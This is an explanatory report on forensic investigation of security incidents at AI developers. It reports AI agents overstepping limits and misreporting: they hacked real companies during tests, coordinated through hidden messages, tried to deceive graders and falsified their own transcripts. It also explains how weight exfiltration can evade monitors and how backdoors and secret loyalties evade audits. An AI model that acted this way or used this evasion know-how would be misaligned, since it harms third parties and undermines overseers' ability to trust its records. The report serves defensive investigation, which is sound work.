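| 50 megabits per second | 3.7 days | 540 gigabytes | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 10.8 gigabytes | 11.6 days |

The fastest transfer is easy to detect but hard to stop in time. Machines meant to be isolated send little to the outside, so a burst of 2 terabytes should set off an alert within minutes. But OpenAI's response on 19 July 2026 took five and a half hours to begin, and a response that slow would start an hour after this copy had finished. At this speed, a developer needs a limit that automatically cuts the connection.

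At 50 megabits per second, the traffic is comparable to a few high-quality video streams and may not trigger an alarm based on speed. It would stand out in daily totals, since few research machines need to send half a terabyte a day to an outside address. Responders would have a couple of days to act.

A thief sending 1 megabit per second, or about 10.8 gigabytes a day, might pass both tests, because software updates and container images can easily add up to a similar amount. Assessors would have to add up months of traffic to see anything odd, and a developer that kept logs for only 90 days would have records of less than half the transfer. If the thief split the data evenly among 100 destinations, each would receive only about 108 megabytes a day, so the total for each sending machine is more revealing than the total for each destination.

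Compression makes it harder to check whether weights were copied. Developers already shrink models up to about fourfold to run them cheaply. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold, and it lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. A thief can compress a model further than a developer can because the thief can repair the stolen copy with a little extra training before using it.

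A 2-terabyte model would shrink to 125 gigabytes. A thief could transfer that in 17 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, which is less time than OpenAI now allows for notifying staff after a monitor raises a concern. The thief could instead try to stay hidden by sending less than 0.7 gigabytes a day over the same 185 days.

Brown and colleagues model a thief's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance that the defender notices on any given day and T is the number of days the copy takes. With p at 1%, a thief who needs 185 days succeeds about 16% of the time, and one who needs 11.6 days succeeds about 89% of the time. They simplify by assuming that p stays the same however much the thief sends. It is also uncertain whether the largest models would still work well after being compressed and restored. They tested the abilities of restored models with up to 7 billion parameters, and for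 larger ones measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. But the match improved with model size, so an assessor looking for an unexplained transfer would be unwise to search only for amounts near 2 terabytes.

Traffic totals are of little use for detecting copied code. A 1-gigabyte repository takes eight seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second and a little over two hours at 1 megabit per second. Assessors have to rely on the repository's own record of who downloaded it. No network record will show that someone carried a disk out of the building.

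### Weights hidden in a model's answers

A server that answers customers has to send them text, so a thief who controls it may not need a separate connection to get stolen data out. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several tokens are often plausible. A compromised server can encode the data in its choices among those tokens, and the answers will still read normally.

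*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting exfiltration by replaying prompts on a trusted server. The model's choice among plausible tokens depends on a random seed, so the server should pick the same tokens when it runs the same prompt with the same seed. A mismatch suggests interference.

Honest servers also produce mismatches, because small rounding differences between processors can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of ordinary answers from four open models. Treating each mismatch as an alarm would therefore cause far too many false alarms. Their method, which Warr worked on at Anthropic, collects evidence over many answers and gives more weight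 to mismatches where the choice between tokens was not close.

The method keeps a score that starts at 1. If 5% of honest answers contain a mismatch of some suspicious kind, an answer that contains one can multiply the score by at most 10.5, and an answer without one can at most halve it. (The full method averages seven such scores, each for a different kind of mismatch.) An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1% chance of setting it off, however long the monitoring continues, provided that the prompts and server software stay like those used for calibration.

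Against a thief who didn't know the seed, the method raised the alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could stay within the near-ties, and on one model leaked about 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without setting off the alarm.

At that rate, leaking even the compressed copy of a trillion-parameter model would take about 33 trillion tokens, which should give a defender time to respond. But leaking a 256-bit secret key would take about 8,400 tokens, or a handful of long answers. The check therefore protects weights much better than keys. Assessors can use it on past traffic only if the developer kept the prompts, answers and seeds, and a developer that has promised customers not to store their prompts won't have those prompts.

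### Planted decoys

Decoys can reveal a theft that left no trace in any log. A canary token is a unique string, such as a working key to an empty account, that alerts its owner when someone uses it. A developer could put a different token in each of its secrets stores, notebooks, code repositories and model weight folders, so that the use of a token also shows which of them the thief read.

The tokens have to be in place before the intruder arrives. They also reveal only thieves who use what they find, so a token that has not triggered an alert is weak evidence that nobody read it. Someone who came for the weights may copy them and never try the keys. For the weights themselves, Brown and colleagues recommend a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the numbers that would let a developer recognise a stolen model. If each copy had its own pattern, the developer could also tell which one had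 leaked. A watermark helps only if the developer can examine the stolen model, so it would not expose a spy agency that runs the model in private.

The largest public test of canary tokens in AI systems was published on 19 November 2026. The security company Dragos planted the tokens in two million prompts to test inference providers, which are companies that run AI models for others (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). It sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Each prompt contained its own web links and credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, so any use of a link or key meant that someone had read that prompt.

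Dragos concluded that attackers had been stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until the researchers told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach, in which a thief took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred keys, and the thief tried some of the keys within hours.

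Canaries also helped the researchers work out where the thief was copying data. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model, so the thief must have been copying traffic as it arrived rather than taking it from a later source such as the model's logs. Keys stolen from two different providers were also used from the same rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both. Some of the stolen prompts had been marked for zero data retention, a setting that is supposed to stop providers from storing prompts but does not prevent someone from copying them as they arrive.

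Other canaries went off without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for AI services had switched on request logging and were reading their customers' prompts. A Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos later identified the lab as MiniMax. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and opened some of them automatically.

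An opened link is therefore ambiguous, because security scanners and web crawlers routinely open links. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when someone uses a key to list an account's storage and then tries to add users, as the October thief did. Scanners don't explain every opened link, though. In one case, somebody posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it from six devices within two minutes. MiniMax has since deleted the recorded links from its security logs, which may be good for its customers' privacy but means that an outside reviewer can no longer use those entries to check the company's account of what happened.

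Dragos sells network monitoring, threat detection and incident response, so it stands to gain from these findings. It also did not name the three breached providers, so outsiders can't check its account of each. Still, part of the evidence comes from companies with no reason to exaggerate. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three of them after its own investigations. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter has not named the three providers either, so they may not be the three that Dragos found.

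*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's confirmation that an intruder downloaded samples of customers' prompts, using a credential that its AI coding agent had put in a public code repository. The samples contained five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The intruder took the samples from a private store of test data, not from live traffic, which the researchers could not have learned from the decoys alone.

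Three breaches is best read as a minimum, because a thief who never tried the keys would have gone unnoticed. It also can't be turned into a rate, because two million is the number of prompts, and many prompts went to the same provider. The study is about stolen prompts, so it provides no evidence about stolen weights. An AI developer could still use the method, which is cheap and found breaches that the providers' own monitoring had missed. OpenRouter is now adapting it to test providers continuously.

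### Hashes, signatures and rebuilding

To check for tampering, assessors recompute each file's cryptographic hash and compare it with a reference value recorded earlier. A mismatch means the file has changed, but the cause may be a damaged disk or an engineer who converted the weights to another number format.

A match proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the reference hash. Suppose an intruder alters the weights on 3 March and the developer records the hash on 5 March, when it approves the model for release. Every later check will pass as long as the altered version is still in place. An intruder with write access to the stored hashes can also replace them to match the altered files.

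Signing a model deals with that last problem. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An intruder who swaps the file and its hash can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The protection fails if the intruder has stolen the key or, like the TanStack attackers, can get altered files into the release process.

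A provenance log covers more of a model's history. It records the data, code, settings and earlier checkpoint that went into each version, and ideally each step is signed. If assessors find that somebody altered a dataset on 10 April, they can use the log to list every model trained on it since, including any trained indirectly through another model's output. They can also pick out the files added or edited while the intruder had access, which may narrow a search from billions of documents to a few thousand.

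For ordinary software, the most thorough check is to do a clean rebuild from source, as with a suspect package, and compare the result with the existing build. Any difference that the build settings don't explain needs investigating. The intruder may have changed the source code itself, so somebody also has to review it, as outside firms did for the network-equipment maker F5 after its breach.

Rebuilding a frontier model by training it again would cost far too much to do as a check. The new weights would not match exactly anyway, because the rounding differences that disturb a replayed answer also occur in training and accumulate. A more realistic option is to rerun a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint and see whether the new weights are close to the recorded ones. This could expose an edit made during that stretch, although rounding differences might hide a small one.

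The table lists what an intruder might change and whether the hash of the finished weights would reveal it.

| What the intruder changed | Does the hash of the weights still match? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, after the developer recorded the hash | No | Storage logs, to find who wrote the file |
| The weights, before the developer recorded the hash | Yes | Earlier checkpoints and a rerun of part of the training |
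| The training data | Yes | Hashes of the data from when it was collected; a search for planted examples |
| The training code | Yes | The code's change history and a line-by-line review |
| The software or settings that run the model | Yes | A rebuild of the software; a replay of past answers on a trusted server |

Checking the hash detects the attack in only one row of the table. A hash of the weights can't reveal poisoned data, because the developer's own training run produces the harmful behaviour and the developer then hashes and signs the resulting weights.

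### Looking for a hidden backdoor

If the records can't rule out tampering, assessors have to examine the model itself. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on a model into sabotage, which makes it perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is easier to find because it lowers test scores. A subverted model may have a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as a particular phrase. Or it may have a secret loyalty, meaning it covertly serves the interests of a person or organisation.

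Banerjee and Aarne consider current models incapable of the most advanced kind of loyalty, in which a model schemes for its master without any trigger. Their assessment is less reassuring after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents coordinated through hidden messages and tried to deceive their graders, though they did so for their own ends and not for an intruder.

Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An attacker can publish that many documents on the internet and wait for a developer to collect them as training data, so a backdoor found after a break-in may be unrelated to the break-in. Assessors should also test models that the developer trained before the break-in. If those have the same backdoor, the cause is probably older.

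Behavioural tests, in which assessors send a model many prompts and examine its answers, are good at finding common behaviour but poor at finding rare triggers. If one prompt in a million sets off a backdoor, 100,000 random prompts have only about a 10% chance of including one. If the trigger is a long password, random prompts will almost certainly not include it. An attacker can also make the backdoor require two conditions, such as a type of code and the name of a particular company, so that the developer's own tests are unlikely to meet both.

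To test this, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained an open model in three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users towards extreme and harmful acts in favour of one politician. The models did this only under narrow conditions and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants. Lamerton and Roger then tried several auditing methods that don't require access to a model's internals, such as writing the start of an answer and letting the model continue, or having an automated auditor question the model.

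Auditors who didn't know whom the model served could hardly tell it from a normal one. Knowing the politician's name helped, but detection rates remained low overall. Assessors may have a slight advantage over a general auditor, because investigating the break-in sometimes identifies the intruder. They can then test the model for loyalty to whoever would have gained from the break-in, though a clean result would still be only weak evidence that the model has no hidden loyalty.

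Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger could identify poisoned examples even when they were only about 3% of the data, although the search wrongly flagged more clean examples as that share fell. In a real attack the share could be far smaller, since 250 poisoned documents in a collection of a billion are 0.000025% of it. The provenance log is therefore valuable, because assessors can use it to decide which part of the data to search first.

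Interpretability tools examine a model's weights and internal activity instead of its answers, so they could in principle reveal a backdoor without anyone having to guess the trigger. But analysts have to know what they are looking for, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned data may leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". They consider this kind of auditing significantly underdeveloped, like the other defences they review. A suspicious pattern inside a model is a good reason to run targeted tests, but a model may still be compromised if analysts find no such pattern.

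The tools are likely to be more useful when assessors have a copy of the model from before the intrusion. If the developer hasn't trained the model since then, subtracting the old weights from the current ones shows exactly which weights changed, and analysts can concentrate on those. If training has continued, nearly every weight will differ for legitimate reasons, and the comparison reveals much less.

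If doubt remains, the developer can return to the last checkpoint from before the intrusion and retrain on data it has checked. That may waste weeks of work on an expensive cluster, so the decision depends on how much access the intruder had and what the model is for. A developer that keeps using the suspect model can apply what Banerjee and Aarne call AI control, which means accepting that nobody can be certain about the model and monitoring its actions closely enough to block harmful ones.

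## Searching the records of AI agents

When the suspected intruder is one of the developer's own AI agents, assessors can read its transcript, including any written reasoning that the developer kept. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its past hacking tests and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic was able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

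### What a transcript adds to other evidence

An AI agent's transcript shows what it did, in order, with its stated reasons. Investigators of an ordinary break-in have to reconstruct events from the machines the intruder touched, and often have to guess what the intruder wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a server log would have recorded only that the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped software package. The transcript also showed the model's reasoning. It first reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then convinced itself that the internet it could see was simulated, and published the package.

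The developer holds its agents' records even when the victim is another company, so its assessors can discover the break-in without waiting for that company to notice.

Assessors can also put the model back into the same situation. For a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited what they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack unprompted in the original run but continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

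The reasoning in a transcript is an account written by the agent under investigation. In July, Anthropic concluded from its models' written reasoning that they had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs on that basis. It had shown outputs from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time and without the earlier context, to fresh copies of the same model, and the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Assessors should therefore report an agent's reasoning as what it wrote, and look for other evidence before claiming that the agent believed it.

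### The steps of a transcript search

A search of transcripts has six steps:

1. Define the forbidden event.
2. Select the runs in which it could have happened.
3. Search them by keyword and with an AI model.
4. Read the hits.
5. Match them to network logs.
6. Notify those affected.

Assessors need to define the forbidden event precisely enough that someone reading the records can check whether it happened. "Misbehaviour" is too vague, but "the agent contacted a machine outside the test network" is usable. In its July review, Anthropic looked for internet access from tests that should have been sealed. That definition would not have worked for a test that AISI began on 25 July, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. In that test, the forbidden event was an action against a real system outside the simulated network, and AISI identified 19 such actions. According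 to OpenAI (2026), whose model was responsible for two of them, nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the internet. Assessors may therefore have to write down a boundary that the test's designers left unstated.

The next step is to select every run in which the event was possible, whether or not anyone suspects it occurred. Assessors need to base this selection on the settings that were actually in force. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were open to the internet, so selecting runs by their intended settings would have missed every relevant run.

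A keyword search is inexpensive and easy to repeat. Software can search millions of transcripts for public network addresses, web addresses or the names of outside services. A match doesn't show whether an agent visited an address or only mentioned it, so assessors use a language model to read the flagged transcripts in context. Running the keyword search first lowers the cost by limiting how many transcripts the model reads. In its later, wider search, Anthropic ran the keyword search over about 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to Claude for review.

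People then have to read the runs with the most serious hits, from where the agent first departed from its task to the end. This is slow work. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity.

Network logs can show whether a connection left the organisation's network. A transcript may show an agent receiving a reply from what looks like a company's website, but that website could be simulated. A matching record at the network's edge, or in the other company's logs, shows that the traffic was real. An outgoing connection that matches no transcript suggests that some transcripts are missing. AISI started with network evidence when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. It contained the activity within about an hour.

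Matching requires accurate times, which transcripts may lack. The transcripts that OpenAI gave to outside investigators in August had approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigators reconstructed them. They found moments when an agent had learned the time from its environment, for instance by checking the machine's date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could attach an action to the wrong login, so the developer would do better to record the time of every action.

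The notice to a victim should include the addresses, times and credentials involved, so that the victim can search its own systems. If an agent has taken passwords that still work, the notice should go out before the analysis is complete. The operators of package registries and other services that the agent used need the same details, because they may know of further victims.

### Anthropic's review of July 2026

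OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. On the first day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had done so, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July, when it was still trying to reach the third organisation.

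All the runs took place in Irregular's test environments. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The table includes a fourth incident that the July review missed.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did | What happened when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
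| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems | Considered the possibility, then dismissed it |
| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet investigated this run in the same depth |

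The first reading of a transcript can understate the harm. In July, Anthropic reported that in the Opus 4.7 runs, the model extracted credentials and gained access to a database. Its September summary adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been on file for about three months before anyone searched for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

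Random sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If a reviewer had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random and read each one perfectly, there would have been only about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six runs. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have needed to read about 55,000 runs.

Finding one bad run would also not have revealed the others. One incident accounted for four of the six bad runs, and the other two incidents occurred in one run each. A random sample of half the runs would have had only about a 23% chance of catching all three incidents. Random samples are useful for estimating how often common behaviour occurs, but a developer that wants to know whether something happened at all has to search every run.

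### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. They contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. The total rose to seven runs, and the earliest known case was about three months older than the company had first reported.

Anthropic blames the mistake on its reliance on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. It chose that method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That was defensible, since three organisations learned within days that someone had been in their systems. The mistake was in how the runs were selected, so reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully could not have corrected it.

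The search that followed covered 481 million transcripts and was deliberately broad. It included non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents is a useful check on the search, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed this search already knew what the four looked like, so it may be worse at finding incidents that look different. Assessors could test a search more thoroughly by planting several dozen invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts, without telling the people who run it.

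The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls Anthropic's search a forensic exercise "on a scale almost no other developer could run". That is probably true of the whole search, but a smaller developer has fewer transcripts to search. The first stage needs little more than a text search, provided the developer has kept the transcripts and knows where they all are.

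### Irregular and its other customers

Two days after Anthropic notified Irregular, the vendor told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also got out of a test. OpenAI reports that the model exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target, and found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI's account of the damage relies on Irregular's investigation, which had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

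Meta confirmed a related case in early August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and admitted that the model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that it changed the victim's internal systems. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's real-time detection of anomalies and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Meta could answer part of this from the transcripts, which should contain the commands that made the changes and show how long the attack ran before anyone stopped it.

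Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the vendor's account. Its engineers had checked whether the fictional company's name was in use but missed a little-known real domain. Such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, which leaves little time to read logs.

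Irregular does not say how many simulations it has run, which makes the rate hard to use. One in 10,000 would mean 20 incidents in 200,000 simulations, for example. It also mentions "a few of our customers" without naming them.

Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario and says every later announcement concerns the same issue Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. A single scenario fits the attacks on the company with the matching name, but Anthropic reported a different scenario for each of its incidents, and Irregular does not discuss the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The open internet connection may be the common cause. If so, investigators need to search the records of every scenario that ran on the same machines.

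Other questions from Martin's 7 August reporting remain unanswered. A spokesperson said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether this meant misconfigurations or undisclosed incidents. The company also did not answer when Martin asked whether its investigation was looking for additional incidents. Irregular's later account describes its audit as still under way.

A developer that keeps its own copy of every transcript from a vendor's tests can avoid relying on these answers. The vendor's network logs are harder to replace. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance how to share transcripts and other forensic evidence, which would save time when several companies have to search for the same event at once.

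Other evaluators have begun to search their own records. In a post on its security, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed update.

### How METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's data

In August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, examined the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI selected and supplied the data, so the investigators had to find out how much of the relevant activity it contained.

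They had two main sources. The first was a copy of the part of the package server that agents had used as a message board. About 1.2 million of its entries began with the prefix that agents used, and many were fragments of larger files. Reassembling them produced more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. The second was the transcripts, which arrived in stages.

OpenAI had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for indicators of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems or the vulnerabilities agents had used. The investigators suspected the set was incomplete. To check, they picked messages at random from the package server and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack.

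Fifteen messages are too few for a firm estimate. Three out of 15 is 20%, but the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) runs from about 7% to 45%. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages and traced 25%, which narrows the interval to about 20% to 30%. Allowing for messages that the search failed to match, METR estimates that the first set contains roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

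The indicators came from what OpenAI already knew about the intrusion, so the search could easily miss agents that contributed in other ways or described their actions in other words. For the second set, OpenAI ran a plain text search for the location of the message board in its test transcripts from 7 to 13 July. This search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, and brought the total to about 1,300.

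The investigators then repeated their test with 100 randomly chosen messages. They matched 93 to the exact action that had written them, and linked six more to an agent in the set or a script it had left running. Most of those six fell in missing parts of the transcripts. The investigators could not trace the last message.

| Messages traced out of 100 | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
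| 93 (METR's matches to an exact action) | 86% to 97% |
| 95 (an illustration) | 89% to 98% |
| 99 (METR's matches to an agent or its script) | 95% to just under 100% |

METR concludes from the 99 matches that agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the message board. The sample alone gives slightly weaker support for that, because the interval starts at about 95%. METR estimates a bit over 90% for the activity itself, which fits the 93 exact matches.

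The test can't detect agents that never wrote to that message board. Agents also exchanged information elsewhere on the package server and on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the server. METR considered this estimate consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully. An assessor with more time would repeat the test with messages from the other places.

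The investigators learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts only after receiving the larger set. If they had stopped at the first set, they would have missed most of the activity and had less reason to distrust some of the records they held.

### AI models as forensic analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read them in the six days they spent at OpenAI. They gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The model searched every transcript 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as attempts to delete messages, and rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance. Other agents then read and summarised the top-rated examples and a random selection of the rest.

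The summaries filled well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR judges that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the code look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action.

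Anthropic found the same weakness when it used the records of its own incidents to test new monitors that read a model's reasoning. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

One remedy would be to have a second analyst judge the commands and outputs with the reasoning removed. This idea has some support, since the fresh copies of Mythos 5 did better when they saw outputs without the surrounding narrative. Removing the reasoning would also remove evidence of intent, so assessors would want both analysts' judgments and would concentrate on the runs where the two differ.

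GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Assessors could reduce this risk by giving part of the work to a model from another developer, although the two models may still make the same mistakes.

AI analysts are nonetheless hard to avoid. METR believes its investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without them. A sensible approach is for AI analysts to find passages for people to read, and for people to also read some of the passages the analysts rejected. If those contain serious events, the search needs to start again with better instructions.

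### Gaps and false entries

Most of the transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. Sometimes a container reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent record, and some transcripts ended too early. The resets alone removed an estimated 3% to 4% of the record of what agents did after finding the message board.

The records covered a bit over 90% of the activity, so an action that happened once had nearly a one in ten chance of falling in a gap, if the gaps were random. They may not have been random, because METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents' own experiments caused some of the resets. If so, gaps would be more common around the behaviour that assessors most want to see. Assessors should list the gaps and check other records for those times.

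Agents had made false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no sign that agents had falsified their records on a large scale. But careful falsification would be harder to spot, and an early search for deception had missed even the obvious cases. A search designed to find false entries identified 96 transcripts but still missed some that the investigators knew about, so 7% is probably too low.

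OpenAI concluded that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors use. But transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied contain false entries, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion unless the graders and monitors use a different record. A developer in this position should say which record its conclusion covers.

Records are much stronger evidence when the agent cannot change them. Some of OpenAI's agents edited or deleted log files, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism produced. The copy of the message board was less secure because OpenAI made it on 20 July, the day after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran the package server. METR thinks it is unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

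A developer should copy each record, as it is made, to storage that no agent can write to. It also needs records from systems that the agent does not control, such as the network's own log of connections. If an agent falsifies its transcript to hide a connection, assessors who compare the transcript with the network log will see traffic that the transcript does not explain. Outside companies' records are useful for the same reason. For example, agents would have had to alter the evidence at both OpenAI and Hugging Face to hide the stolen credentials that linked the two companies' investigations.

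## Choosing an independent reviewer and agreeing the terms

METR and Redwood discovered how little of the attack their first records covered because they could test the data, object to it and go back for more. A stricter agreement could have limited them to one visit, with no right to ask for more data. The value of an outside review depends heavily on such terms, and a developer can settle most of them before an incident happens.

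### What an outsider adds

A developer that investigates itself has reasons to find little. A confirmed breach may start a reporting deadline, and the people searching the logs may be the ones who closed earlier alerts. An outside reviewer has no such decisions to defend, but using one only partly solves the problem, because a reviewer who hopes for more work or access also has something to lose.

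Outsiders may also have skills that the developer lacks, or read the same evidence differently. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first described the attack as a theft of benchmark solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the hidden text that each task asked for, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining it in an unapproved way. Assessors who expect a theft of answers would search where answers are stored, while assessors who know that the agents wanted to fool the scorer would also check the grading system and the logs for tampering.

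A finding of no breach is easier to believe when the reviewer was free to report a breach. Preparing for a review can also uncover incidents. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

A developer should stop automatic deletion without waiting for a signed contract, because a reviewer can't examine evidence that has been deleted. METR and Redwood could not recover the activity that container resets had erased, and could only estimate how much was missing.

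### Four kinds of reviewer

A forensic firm is the natural choice for finding out who got in and how far they went. Its staff specialise in examining disks, memory and logs, and may recognise an intruder's methods from other cases. Companies often hire such firms through their lawyers, because work done to help lawyers give advice is commonly protected from disclosure in a lawsuit. That protection can encourage the company's employees to speak frankly to the investigators, but it also gives the company a reason never to publish the findings.

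OpenAI lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist its outside counsel, and describes the firm's job as "to validate key findings" and to help identify improvements in technology, policies and procedures. Validating findings is a smaller task than searching for a compromise, because it only involves checking whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. An assessor who starts with the records may find something the company never suspected. OpenAI doesn't specify which findings CrowdStrike checked, or whether the firm also searched for a compromise itself.

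In March 2026, an intruder stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models. METR reports that its security consultant, Calif, validated METR's own findings and carried out a separate compromise assessment. An AI developer can ask for both services.

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Redwood know how to read agents' transcripts, run experiments on models and judge whether an agent's stated reasons fit its actions. They are also used to publishing. But they are small and don't specialise in searching disks and login records. METR brought in Calif, which suggests that a developer shouldn't expect METR to do a full forensic search on its own.

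A code-review firm can establish whether somebody inserted something harmful into source code or a build system, as the outside reviewers did for F5. A developer needs one when an intruder had write access to code. At an AI company, the review should cover the code that trains and grades models as well as the code shipped to customers. The review won't show who logged in or whether anyone copied the weights.

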